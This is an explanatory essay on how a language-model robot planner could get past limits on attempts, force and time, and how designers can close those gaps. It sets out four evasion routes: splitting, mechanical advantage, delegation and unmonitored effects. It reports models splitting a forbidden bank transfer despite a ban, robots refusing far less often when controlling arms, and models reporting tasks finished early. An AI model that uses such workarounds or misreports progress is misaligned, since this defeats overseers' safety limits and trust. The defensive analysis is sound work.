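# How a capable robot planner could route around external limits on attempts, force and time

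## Limits on attempts, force and time, and what it means to game them

Robots that take their plans from a language model usually work under limits that the model does not set and cannot change. Each limit caps something a machine can measure, such as how many times the robot has tried, how hard it pulls or how long it has been working. Suppose a household robot has to open a stuck kitchen drawer. Its maker allows three attempts, 50 newtons of pull (about the weight of a five-kilogram sack of potatoes) and 60 seconds. Once the robot reaches any of these limits, it must stop or ask someone.

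Each limit is a proxy for a different concern. The attempt limit exists because yanking the same handle twenty times loosens its screws, and because a person would have called for help long before then. The force limit keeps the front on the drawer and protects any fingers nearby. The time limit bounds how long a motor can heat up, how long an arm can block the kitchen, and how far the room can change from the picture the robot is acting on. These limits are ambiguous until someone writes down how the robot measures attempts, force and time. A tug that the robot breaks off halfway may or may not count as an attempt, the 50 newtons may be measured at the wrist or at the drawer front, and the clock may or may not run while the model is computing.

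### Planner, controller, monitor

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by the group Grid Robotics, describes the usual arrangement. The planner, at the top, is a language model together with the software around it, which the survey calls the harness. It reads the request, picks the next step, looks at what happened, and decides whether to continue, retry, change the plan, ask or stop. The controller, at the bottom, turns the chosen step into motor commands in a loop that runs roughly 50 to 1,000 times a second. Ready-made skills such as "grasp the handle" sit between the planner and the controller. A monitor, meaning the sensors and code that measure a limited quantity or judge an action, runs alongside. In the survey's design, it can make the controller stop the arm without waiting for the planner.

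An external limit is a budget that software or hardware enforces and that the planner cannot edit. For the drawer, the force cap belongs in the controller. The attempt counter belongs in the harness, where the survey recommends recording every call with its task, attempt number and final status. But a harness is code and data, and the survey lists several recent robot agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own tools, skills and recovery rules. A budget stored among those files is external only if the file permissions prevent the planner from editing it.

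Speed is the clearest reason to enforce the limit outside the model. People start to correct their grip about 74 milliseconds after an object begins to slip. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind much of the recent work, took 7.7 seconds per decision on the hardest routes of one simulated navigation test, and a robot can pull the front off a drawer in far less time than that.

The other reason for external limits is that models can judge badly. The survey reports a test called RoboHarm, in which six frontier models refused 72% of harmful requests given as text but only 18% when they were controlling a real robot arm. Models also tend to report a task as finished before it is. In the survey's design, the lower layers therefore enforce hard limits on force and speed, so that a stop takes effect even if the model or the harness fails.

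### Harm, and the number that stands in for it

The designer of a limit cares about some harm, H: a splintered drawer, a bruised hand. No sensor reads H directly, so the designer picks a quantity M that a sensor can read, and caps it at a level L. Let P be the set of plans that the planner can find and the robot can carry out. The worst harm that the limit lets through is then

W(L) = the largest value of H(p), over all plans p in P with M(p) ≤ L.

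A limit works if the worst harm the robot could do while staying within it is tolerable. Nobody can list every plan available to the robot, so in practice the designer assumes that doing more damage takes more force, more attempts or more time. That assumption fails if even one available plan does a lot of harm while using little of what the limit measures.

Under the formula, enlarging P can raise W(L) but never lower it. The same 50-newton cap may therefore be sound with one planner and unsound with its successor, even though the arm and sensor are unchanged. A new tool in the kitchen drawer or a person willing to help also enlarges P.

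The formula also shows why lowering the cap L is often a poor fix. A lower L excludes a troublesome plan only if that plan uses a fair amount of M. If the plan uses hardly any, the designer would have to lower L until the robot could not open even a working drawer. Choosing an M closer to H is usually better.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes the same gap in machine learning terms. It distinguishes an ideal specification (what the designer wants), a design specification (the stand-in the designer writes down) and a revealed specification (what the system does). Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that has to carry a mug across a room promptly and without breaking anything. The design specification might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. H belongs to the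 ideal specification and M to the design specification. Rudner and Toner add that no widely applicable test can guarantee that the ideal and revealed specifications will agree, and this still looks right for limits on robots.

### Specification gaming

In the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition concerns objectives, which a system tries to get more of, but it also applies to limits with one change. A system that earns a reward has a reason to push the measured number as high as it can, whereas a planner under a budget only has to keep the measured number M under the limit L while it pursues something else. In both cases, the term describes how behaviour relates to a written rule and doesn't imply a motive.

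A well-known physical example comes from Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a simulated robot arm, by trial and error, to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm was unlikely to stack the bricks by chance, so they gave part of the reward for intermediate steps. In the published version, the arm gets 0.25 points once the first brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1.0 for a finished stack. They justify the partial reward in the paper's table of rewards, noting that the brick can only be that high if the arm is holding it.

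That is an assumption about every available plan, and it failed while the team was still designing the reward. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward used the wrong reference point, the height of the brick's bottom face, so the arm collected it by turning the brick upside down. Their fix also requires the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues encountered a related failure in which the arm held on to the first brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have ended the reward for grasping.

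The other example used real hardware. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learning algorithm on board a small Mindstorms robot. In one task the robot earned reward for staying on a marked path. Instead of following the path around its bends, as might be expected, it learned to drive up and down the first straight stretch, which kept it on the path indefinitely. Its only actions were forward, left and right, but it could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of them. The sensors were too crude to support a reward for position along the path, so the fix was an extra reward for moving forward.

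The robot had no reverse action, and the designer had reasoned from the list of actions, which did not establish what the actions could do in combination. Designers of attempt and force budgets reason the same way when they check each permitted action by itself.

Some bad outcomes under a budget are accidents rather than gaming, and the two need different remedies. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an accident that happened while two staff teams were programming robot dogs to fetch beach balls. One dog received a command to walk at one metre per second for five seconds while people sat at a table less than five metres ahead. Speed and duration were both modest, so a cap on either would have let the command through. This was an accident because the command came from someone misjudging a distance, not from a search that found low values as a way to reach a goal. Better sensing or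 a second look at the command prevents most mistakes of this sort, but helps less against a planner that keeps looking for actions the rule still allows.

If the planner plainly disobeys and sends a fourth pull after the counter has reached three, M exceeds L, and a working enforcement layer will refuse the pull and log it. Gaming is harder to notice because every number the designer chose to record is within bounds. If the planner instead changed the counter itself, it would be tampering with the measurement, which Krakovna and colleagues treat separately as reward tampering.

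Some unforeseen solutions are welcome. Suppose the robot sees through the gap that a ladle is standing upright inside the drawer. It slides a spatula in, presses the ladle flat, and opens the drawer with 5 newtons. M and H are both low. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on the same spectrum as the flipped brick. Their example of a welcome one is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. They say that there is no objective way to tell welcome novelty from the unwelcome kind.

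This seems slightly too pessimistic for limits. If the same spatula had worked as a lever with a ratio of ten to one, a wrist reading of 20 newtons would have meant 200 at the drawer front, and the front might have split. H distinguishes that case from the pressed ladle, and a designer can write H down beforehand ("no part of the drawer carries more than so much load"). An inspector can then use it to sort most unexpected solutions. If the designer wrote down only M, Krakovna and colleagues are right, and the argument afterwards will be about taste.

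### How well language models drive robots

How much of this matters in practice depends on how large P already is. In *Robot-Use Agents*, published in September 2026, Phillip Isola of MIT argues that P is about to grow quickly. He describes language models that control a robot body as a tool, much as they would use a calculator or a web browser. For years researchers held that such models were too slow and too poor at spatial reasoning and physics to do this. Isola thinks these objections are starting to disappear. He also says that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems, and that latency and reliability remain limits, especially where safety matters.

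His main point is more about how easily the model could spread than about its skill. The model runs in the cloud and is not tuned to any one body, so a software update could give a robot a far more capable planner without new sensors or motors. This is a problem for budgets because somebody chose the 50-newton limit with the old planner in mind, and nothing about the update would prompt anyone to reconsider it.

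Results from 2026 support both parts of Isola's view. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that models' ability depended heavily on how they controlled the robot. They completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks when they steered a simulated arm directly, and did much better when they supervised a policy that had already learned to move the arm. Within weeks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 0.88% for a model of the previous generation using the same interface. Astra also outperformed all 40 public policies trained for such work, and has since scored far higher on the same tasks with better tools.

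There has been progress on real machines too. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone with a real robot dog, finished four tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds. Human teams had needed 181 minutes with help from an earlier Claude model and 361 minutes without it.

Models do worse on broader tests. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) tested three frontier models on 25 simulated tasks, and no model completed any of them. On an easier set, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 32%.

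Latency is harder to fix. When Astra issued arm movements itself, each call took 18.56 seconds, so a 60-second budget for the drawer would allow three decisions. On one real arm, frontier agents needed about 30 minutes for tasks that a person does in 20 seconds. Many simulated tests hide this delay by pausing the world until the model responds. On the hard routes of the navigation test mentioned above, models completed 19.8% of runs safely when the world paused and 0.7% when it kept moving. They also had about twelve times as many collisions in the moving world.

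A designer may count only the seconds in which the arm moves, so that the robot has time to finish a task. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* quotes an estimate that RoboDojo's budgets allow the arm between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, while the model spends 55 minutes computing on average. Sixty seconds of motion is therefore a very different limit from sixty seconds of total time. Counting motion also doesn't track how out of date the robot's view of the room has become, so a designer who does this needs a separate cap on the age of the observation behind each action.

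The models can often produce a plan that they cannot yet carry out physically. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), a language model produced a valid plan for all ten tasks set for a real service robot, but the robot completed only six because of errors in recognition and localisation. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had Astra state its immediate intention with every action across twelve manipulation benchmarks. Only 0.2% of its failed actions went to a different object, category or order from the one it had stated. Fumbled grasps were the most common failure overall, and poor alignment was the main problem in tight-fitting tasks. For now, this clumsiness keeps P smaller than planning ability alone would make it, but it would be unwise to count it as a safeguard, given how fast the scores improved this year.

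Because the robots are clumsy, they also need retries, so limits on attempts affect them directly. Du and colleagues found at least one failed action in 49.8% of successful episodes (an episode is one run of a task, from start to reset). Astra eventually recovered from 57.7% of its failed actions, and about a third of those recoveries came more than ten actions later. In a real-robot test in *CarryOn* (2026), someone removed the object during the task. A system allowed one attempt recovered in 9 of 20 trials, and a system allowed three recovered in 18 of 20, although the two also differed in another setting. Step limits matter just as much. When evaluators recounted one system's RoboDojo results under the benchmark's own step limit, its success rate fell from 47.1% to 1.0%, because 97 of its 99 successes had come after the limit.

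Tight budgets therefore reduce performance, and a planner will run into them often. How it responds depends largely on its design. The survey advises that after a failure the planner should change whatever caused it, such as the grasp point after a slip, rather than repeat the call. This is sensible for a stuck drawer, but when the obstacle is a cap, the same habit leads to what alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the plan closest to the forbidden one among those the prohibition does not cover. Training the habit away would also remove the recoveries that make these robots useful, so preventing such workarounds depends mostly on how the limit is defined.

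### Four routes past a budget

Most of the known ways in which an effect gets past a budget fall under four heads.

- Splitting divides one forbidden action into several permitted ones, and it succeeds where the budget covers each action separately, so the repair is a running total for the whole goal.
- Mechanical advantage turns a small force at the motor into a large one at the point of effect, the place where the robot's action acts on a person or object, and the cap has to apply there.
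- Delegation passes the capped action to a person or another machine whose effort the robot's monitor does not count, which a designer can prevent by attaching the budget to the result, whoever brings it about.
- What monitors miss, because it happens out of view or after the clock has stopped, uses up none of the budget, so the designer needs a second and independent measurement of the harm itself.

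## A payment agent that split a forbidden transfer, and attempt counters that reset

Splitting is easiest to follow with money, because a ledger records every step and the total. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) set up a simulated bank and told two language models that no single transfer could exceed 1,000 dollars and that they must not split a payment to get round that limit. In some runs a model split the payment anyway.

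### The simulated bank

Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each received the same requests under three conditions. In the first, the model could only reply in text. In the other two, it also had a tool that moved money and a tool that wrote to a log. The bank blocked forbidden transfers in one of these two conditions, and recorded them but let them through in the other. Both models always gave their most probable output, so that chance would not affect the comparison.

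The requests were of five kinds, with 50 of each. Baseline requests added little or no pressure. Ambiguous ones described the transfer as an internal adjustment, complex ones required some arithmetic first, and the rest claimed either administrative authority or an emergency. None of them asked the model to evade anything. With three conditions and two models, that makes 1,500 instances. When the models had tools, they attempted or completed a forbidden transfer at these rates:

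| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguity | 85% | 76% |
| Complexity | 82% | 57% |
| Authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never recommended anything that broke the rules. Mistral recommended violations for 2% of the authority requests and 18% each of the complex and emergency requests, so the abstract's claim that both models complied perfectly in text is wrong.

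In one example, a request to move 2,000 dollars to Account B as an internal correction restated the limit. In text, the model refused and cited the limit. In the bank that let everything through, it said it would make two separate transactions and sent 1,000 dollars twice. In the bank that blocked violations, it tried to send the full 2,000 dollars at once, and the bank stopped it.

If the measured quantity M is the size of one transfer, each transfer in the two-part plan has M = 1,000, exactly the cap, even though 2,000 dollars leave the account. If M is the sum of all transfers that serve the same request, the second transfer would bring M to 2,000, and the bank can refuse it.

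### How far the evidence goes

The percentages in the table cover every forbidden transfer, including a plain attempt to send 2,000 dollars in one go, so they are not rates of splitting. Yu and colleagues mention splitting in "several instances" but give no count.

The bank in the example would also have accepted the single transfer, so the example doesn't show a split getting past an enforced cap. The model proposed the split in its first reply, so it wasn't reacting to a refusal. The first replies for the two banks differ even though the prompt and settings were the same, which is hard to explain for a model that always gives its most probable output.

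Another comparison in the paper is weaker than it looks. Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted violations on 82% of complex requests but completed them on only 41%, and they credit the difference to the blocking. The 82% seems to cover 100 runs, half of them in each bank. If Llama broke the rule equally often in both, it would complete half its violations because half the runs had no blocking. The drop from 82% to 41% would then mostly reflect how the runs were divided, rather than how the model behaved.

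Both models are also small and old compared with those that now control robots, and the requests were stress tests. Newer models may follow a written ban more faithfully, but they are certainly better at finding workarounds. The experiment establishes that a model can split a payment on a harmless request even when its instructions ban splitting, but not which of these two effects is larger in newer models.

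The same gap exists in the design of real payment systems. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between software agents on blockchains, finds that spending policies typically check the amount and recipient of each transaction but not the running total. Payments that are each valid can therefore add up to more than the user intended, through repetition, splitting or timing. Several agents working together can also spread the payments among themselves. The survey bases this on how the policies work and doesn't estimate how often such overspending happens.

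### How banking law adds transactions together

Banks dealt with splitting long before software agents existed. Under the *Aggregation* rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a bank must treat multiple cash transactions as one, and report it, if it knows that they were made by or for the same person and total more than 10,000 dollars in or out in one business day. The rule covers all the bank's domestic branches and applies whatever the customer's reasons for making several transactions. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day.

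One bank asked FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers these rules, how to treat deposits that had gone into three accounts on the same day, including 9,000 dollars for a customer's wholesale food business. The rule applies to the person behind the transactions, so opening another account does not start another count. In a second case, a customer gave cash to one agent of a money-transfer firm and then 7,000 dollars to another agent, for the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the firm knew about both. Similarly, if two programs take turns pulling at a drawer, neither has a record of the other's pulls, and only a system above them can add up the total.

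A separate law makes the splitting itself a crime. Title 31 of the U.S. Code, in *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids structuring transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The law also applies to deposits split across several days, which the daily total doesn't catch. Someone who deposits 9,000 dollars on each of five days never reaches the threshold, because the count resets each day, but commits an offence if the purpose was to avoid the report.

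The adding-up rule is the better model for a robot, because a designer rarely knows why a planner produced a particular plan and can't deter it with a prison sentence. The consequence of reaching the threshold also suits a robot. Depositing more than 10,000 dollars is legal and only brings in someone who can look at the deposit, and a robot that reaches its limit may similarly ask for help.

Lowering the threshold helps less. Some businesses near the US southwest border must now report cash transactions of 1,000 dollars or more, but FinCEN is also encouraging them to report transactions that appear structured to stay below that amount, according to *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (National Law Review, 2026).

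### What counts as an attempt

A limit of three attempts needs rules for what counts as an attempt, what the count belongs to, and when it resets to zero. Existing robot software has such rules in code that helps a robot get past temporary failures. They suit that purpose but can fail badly when a designer relies on the same counter to protect a drawer.

Many robots organise their skills in a behaviour tree, a branching program in which each node runs the nodes below it and passes up a result such as success or failure. Documentation hosted by ROS, the Robot Operating System project, gives an example in which one library's retry node allows three attempts at a skill called OpenDoor. The node's source code, ROS's *retry_node.cpp*, adds one to the count each time the skill fails. It resets the count to zero when the skill succeeds, when the last permitted attempt fails, and when another part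 of the program halts the node.

A pull that the robot breaks off halfway can therefore go uncounted and erase the count of earlier failures. Suppose the handle has slipped twice and a child walks past during the third pull. The robot rightly halts the skill, and when it starts again it has three new attempts. The counter also resets if all three pulls fail and the planner runs that branch of the tree again. The code also rereads the maximum after each failure, in case one of the nodes below has changed it. Anyone who wanted an external limit would have to stop those nodes from changing the maximum.

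Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2, differs slightly in that it counts recoveries. Its recovery node runs a main action and, if that fails, runs a recovery action before trying again. According to Nav2's *RecoveryNode* documentation, the user sets the number of recoveries, so a setting of three allows four runs of the main action. In Nav2's source file *recovery_node.cpp*, a skipped recovery "does not count as a retry". The node then returns a failure with its count unchanged, and whatever called it can call it again.

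Sometimes the budget counts the planner's decisions instead of the robot's movements. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) allows a simulated arm at most 11 calls to its language model per trial, including calls that produce rejected plans or whose answers are discarded. But the arm can also retry a movement, a grasp or a release within a single action, without calling the model. The budget limits how often the robot consults the model, but a designer who wanted to protect a fragile handle would need to count the arm's physical attempts instead.

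### What the count belongs to

Many limits apply to a single episode. In *CarryOn*, a robot that fails to retrieve a dropped object moves back to an earlier pose, opens its gripper and continues with what remains of the episode's budget. The retries can't lengthen that episode, but the next episode starts with a full budget even if the object is still lying where it fell.

Restarts can be sensible. *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026) describes a robot system with a skill called "Go Home and Retry", which moves the arm back to a reusable posture after an exhausted or unproductive run and returns control to the planner. Under the system's rules, repeated failed recoveries should lead to a new plan or an end to the task, which is good advice. But if attempts are counted per plan, a new plan allows three more pulls. A battery change or a person saying "try again" could also reset the count, and time limits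 that restart with each call have the same weakness.

If attempts are counted per skill, the count survives a restart but may be lost when the model improves the skill. In *VLCP* (2026), the model GPT-5.5 writes new helper functions while it controls a robot and saves them in a library that later episodes can use. Suppose a function called pull_handle has failed three times on a sticking drawer, so the model writes pull_handle_slowly. That is a reasonable response, but if the counter tracks attempts by function name, the new function starts from zero.

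If attempts are counted per drawer, neither a restart nor a new function resets the count, as long as the robot recognises the drawer. Vijayakumar and colleagues' system remembers objects that go out of view and does not treat them as new when they reappear, but its memory starts empty with each task. A robot that labelled the drawer "drawer_1" yesterday and "drawer_4" today would start a new count.

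Counting attempts per goal also covers changes of method, such as pulling at the drawer's lower edge after the handle has failed. But goals have the same naming problem as skills, because planners routinely split and reword them. "Open the drawer" may become "fetch the ladle" after a few failures. The label should therefore come from the person's original request, and the count must be stored outside the model, since a planner that has lost its older context may have no record of the earlier pulls.

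### What the resets do to the risk

If each pull has probability p of breaking the drawer, and the pulls are independent, the probability that at least one of n pulls breaks it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 4%, the cumulative probability is 11.5% over three pulls. Over five episodes of three pulls, it rises to 45.8%, even though the robot keeps to its limit in every episode.

The assumption that every pull carries the same risk matters a great deal. Pulling may loosen the screws, so the risk rises with each attempt. Or most drawers may be sturdy and a few fragile, in which case a drawer that has survived several pulls is probably sturdy. The table compares three cases, all with a 4% risk on the first pull.

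| Assumption | Broken after 3 pulls | Broken after 15 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Every pull carries a 4% risk | 11.5% | 45.8% |
| The risk rises by one percentage point per pull | 14.3% | 82.9% |
| One drawer in ten breaks at 40% per pull, the rest never | 7.8% | 10.0% |

Resetting the attempt counter does the most harm where damage accumulates, and loosened screws are one of the main reasons for limiting attempts. In the last case, most of the damage happens within the first episode, so a persistent counter would prevent little of it. The designer would do better to have the robot check how solid the drawer is before it first pulls.

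### An average limit per episode

The standard mathematics of safe reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) has the same gap. A constrained Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At step h the robot is in state s_h and takes action a_h, which earns a reward r and incurs a cost c. The aim is to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that will

maximise E[ Σ r(s_h, a_h) ]  subject to  E[ Σ c(s_h, a_h) ] ≤ d,

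where the sums run over one episode, E is the average over many runs, and d is the budget. If each pull costs 1, then d = 3 allows an average of three pulls per episode. Averages add up, so over K episodes the constraint allows Kd, which is 15 pulls for five episodes and has no upper limit as K grows.

The constraint applies to an average over episodes, so a single episode can exceed the limit. A policy that pulls six times in half the episodes and not at all in the other half satisfies d = 3. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result on a simulated double pendulum. Policies trained with two standard methods met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others.

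*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) covers both the per-episode limit and a single budget B for all K episodes. Under the single budget, its algorithm plans to use slightly less than B/K in each episode. It may also start an episode with a "null action", which earns no reward and uses none of the budget. In the drawer example, the null action would be to leave the drawer alone.

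They prove that with high probability the total stays within B, even while the algorithm is still learning. But the proof requires B to be larger than the algorithm's accumulated error, which grows roughly with the square root of K. The guarantee suits limits on fuel or motor wear over thousands of episodes. Three pulls are far too few to learn how much a particular drawer can take, so a plain counter has to enforce that limit.

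### Carrying the remaining budget

Sootla and colleagues' own method makes the remaining budget part of what the policy observes. They call the remainder z and update it after every step:

z_(t+1) = (z_t − l(s_t, a_t)) / γ,  with z_0 = d.

Here l is the safety cost of the step and γ is a discount factor, which they set to 1 in their experiments, so z is the remaining budget. Once z falls below zero, every further step carries an infinite penalty in the theory and a large fixed one in practice. The policy can become more careful as the budget shrinks. In theory, this method keeps every run within the budget, not just the average. The trained policies did so on a pendulum task, but a few runs exceeded the budget in a more complicated navigation test.

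Hiding z from the policy made it overcautious on the double pendulum, where it left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. Telling the planner how many attempts remain may therefore help it use them well, as long as something else enforces the limit.

However, z returns to d at the start of every episode, so K episodes can still use a total of Kd. The obvious change is to start each episode with the budget left over from the previous one. Sootla and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that a policy could cope with it. They trained policies with a budget of 60 and then ran them with budgets of 40 and 80. These policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, though some runs exceeded the limit. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the limit more reliably. The method handles one constraint at a time, whereas the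 drawer has limits on attempts, force and time.

Later work has improved how agents use the budget within an episode. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts the starting budget during training to reduce violations while the policy is learning. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) works out beforehand whether the remaining budget is enough to finish safely, and removes unsafe actions before the policy can choose them. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining budget and time into a cap on the next action. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each episode has its own budget, and the bound applies to the average amount used across episodes. All four define the budget over one episode or a fixed number of steps, so the designer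 must decide what happens to the budget when that period ends.

### A counter that outlasts the episode

The fix is a persistent counter tied to the drawer and the person's request, and stored where the planner can't edit it. It counts an attempt as soon as the pull exceeds the force of a normal opening, before the outcome is known. After three attempts the robot stops, and only a person or an inspection can reset the counter. The interrupted pull, the attempt in the new episode and the call to pull_handle_slowly then all count toward the same limit of three.

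Success should not reset the attempt counter, because a drawer can open on the third hard pull with its screws half out. If several programs or robots share the counter, they also need a lock that lets only one of them update it at a time. Otherwise, two programs could both read that one attempt remains, and both pull. *VLCP* uses such a lock for its shared skill files.

This kind of counter reduces performance somewhat, because clumsy robots often need several tries and a persistent counter allows three in total instead of three per episode. The force condition limits this loss. If every pull counted, a drawer that works perfectly would soon be off limits. A robot will also stop too early if it mistakes two drawers for one, or pull too often if it mistakes one drawer for two.

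Refilling the counter also takes up people's time, and someone who gets many such requests may start approving them without looking. If the risk is 4% per pull, a person who refills the counter four times and changes nothing ends up with the same 45.8%. An inspection helps when it leads someone to tighten the screws, free whatever is jamming the drawer, or decide that the ladle isn't worth it.

Each attempt can count toward both the drawer's limit and the request's limit, with the planner stopping when it reaches either one. This causes more interruptions, but it closes the gaps that each limit would leave on its own. If only the drawer has a limit, a planner that reaches it may start on the cabinet door next to it, which is the nearest unblocked strategy. A limit on the request alone would allow three more pulls at the same drawer with every new request.

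## A weightlifting arm and a tire-lifting robot that exceeded their static limits

A force limit can fail within a single attempt. A moving robot can gather speed over a long distance and lose it over a short one, and the force at the end may be far above its static limit, the largest load or force it can hold without moving. Designers often start from that static limit and assume that a robot with weak motors can do little damage. A simulated arm from 2001 and a four-legged robot from 2025 both moved loads that looked too heavy for them. The engineers wanted heavier lifts than the motors or the data sheet seemed to allow, and ordinary optimisation found the motions. Neither robot was evading a safety limit, but a planner working under a force cap could find such motions in the same way.

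### An arm that learned to lift

Rosenstein and Barto (2001), in *Robot Weightlifting by Direct Policy Search*, trained a simulated arm to lift weights, starting from a crude hint. Rosenstein (2003), in *Learning to Exploit Dynamics for Robot Motor Coordination*, describes the experiments in full. The arm moves in a vertical plane and has three links, each one metre long with a mass of one kilogram. A motor at each joint can apply at most 50 newton-metres of torque (turning force). The arm has five seconds to bring a load at its tip to an upright position, without hitting an obstacle or turning a joint too far.

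The learning program had no model of the arm's physics. A controller that drove the joints directly towards their final angles could lift the empty arm, but failed with a load of just half a kilogram. Rosenstein then supplied an intermediate posture that kept the arm clear of the obstacle and brought the load closer to the first joint. With this posture, the arm could lift about 2 kilograms before any learning.

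A random search then repeatedly changed the controller's settings slightly, tried a lift, and kept the settings that had needed the least effort so far. Two settings determined when to switch from one target posture to the next, and another 24 determined the postures themselves and how the motors responded to errors. The load grew by 0.25 kilograms every 250 trials.

The search usually found a lift in which the arm passed near the intermediate posture and then rose with difficulty, more slowly with heavier loads. Rosenstein found a better lift by chance, when one "lucky" trial, with sensor noise and variation in the intermediate posture both at their maximum, went through a completely different set of postures. This "reversal" builds up speed early and relies on momentum for much of the lift. After Rosenstein moved the intermediate posture to suit the reversal, the search found it regularly.

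| Method | Payload |
|---|---|
| Straight to the final posture, no learning | Less than 0.5 kg |
| Through an intermediate posture, no learning | About 2 kg |
| Standard lift after learning | Failure usually between 4 and 5 kg |
| Reversal after learning | 9.25 kg in one example |

The last figure is the best case on show, and the average maximum over 25 runs was no higher than 8 kilograms.

Much of the gain came from coordinating the joints. Each motor initially corrected only the error at its own joint, but the search could also make it respond to errors at the other two. This raised the maximum payload by more than 75% for the standard lift and more than tenfold for the reversal. Without this coordination, the arm could lift less with the reversal than with the standard lift. No joint exceeded 50 newton-metres, so a monitor that checked the joints one at a time would have recorded no violation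 in any of these lifts.

The experiment is a rare measurement of how W(L), the worst outcome that a cap L allows, can grow as the set of plans P grows. If payload stands in for harm, W(50 newton-metres) rose from below half a kilogram with the first controller to at least 9.25 kilograms after the search, with the same arm and the same cap.

Rosenstein repeated the task on a cheap real robot with small servomotors. Learning roughly doubled its payload, and both before and after learning, it lifted about 50% more with the reversal than with the standard lift. The robot couldn't measure torque, so it learned to lift quickly instead of with little effort. The result confirms that such motions work with friction and loose gears, but it doesn't show how hard the motors were working.

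### Why 50 newton-metres was enough

Suppose the simulated arm holds 9.25 kilograms straight out to the side. The load is 3 metres from the first joint. If each link's mass is spread evenly, the centres of the links are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 metres from it. Gravity then exerts a torque of

9.81 × (9.25 × 3 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5) ≈ 316 newton-metres,

more than six times what the motor can supply. The links alone account for 44 newton-metres, so the arm's static limit at full reach is a load of only about 0.2 kilograms.

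But the arm never has to hold that posture. If it folds so that the load is half a metre out, the load itself needs only 45 newton-metres. The motors also don't have to support the load at every moment, as long as they do enough work over the whole movement. Work is torque multiplied by the angle turned, in radians. A motor that applies 50 newton-metres through 150 degrees, or 2.62 radians, supplies

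50 × 2.62 ≈ 131 joules,

enough to raise 9.25 kilograms by 1.4 metres. Raising the load from the lowest point of the arm's reach to the highest, a distance of 6 metres, would take about 633 joules including the links. The three motors could supply this by turning through a combined 725 degrees at full torque. If the arm swings back and forth, each motor can add work on every pass, which is how a child gets a playground swing going.

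Stepura and Dayan, in *Increasing Weightlifting Ability of Robotic Manipulators*, found the same effect in the simplest possible arm, a rod with one motor. They searched for the lift that used the least energy, and all three optimisation methods produced a swing that grew until the lift was complete.

Rosenstein also analysed how a swing turns into a lift, using a second simulated arm with unequal links and torque limits of 100, 30 and 4 newton-metres. Holding its 6.5-kilogram load at full reach would take about 206 newton-metres. The arm first swung the load downwards into a posture where its links nearly lined up, and 0.92 seconds into the movement the load shot upwards. Almost all of this upward acceleration came from speed the arm already had, and that contribution peaked at 196 metres per second squared, about twenty times gravity. A load moving in a circle needs a strong pull towards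 the centre, which straightened links can supply through their structure with little motor torque. The arm then folded, which made it easier to add energy, and spent the rest of the lift mainly turning speed into height.

### What a blow or a straight arm does to a force cap

The same physics applies to the stuck kitchen drawer. Suppose the drawer slides freely for 5 centimetres and then catches. With its contents it has a mass of 2 kilograms, and the robot pulls it with a steady 20 newtons, well under the 50-newton cap. After a tenth of a second the drawer is moving at 1 metre per second and reaches the catch. If it stops within 5 milliseconds, the average force on the catch is

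F = m × v / t = 2 × 1 / 0.005 = 400 newtons.

That is twenty times the robot's pull, because the drawer stopped in a twentieth of the time it took to speed up. If the catch behaves like a spring, the peak force is higher, at about 630 newtons.

A sensor at the wrist measures the pull on the handle. The 400 newtons come from the drawer's own momentum and act at the catch, so the sensor may not register them at all. Even if it did, a controller that runs 1,000 times a second would get only five readings while the drawer is stopping. That is too little time for the motors to remove the momentum, so the limit has to apply before the impact.

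A slow robot can also work around a cap on joint torque by straightening its arm. Pei and Ivanov explain in *Planning with Purpose* that when an arm is fully straight, its structure carries any force along its length and the joints need no torque. Weightlifters use this when they lock their elbows. Pei and Ivanov planned lifts that favour such postures and ran them on a real three-link arm.

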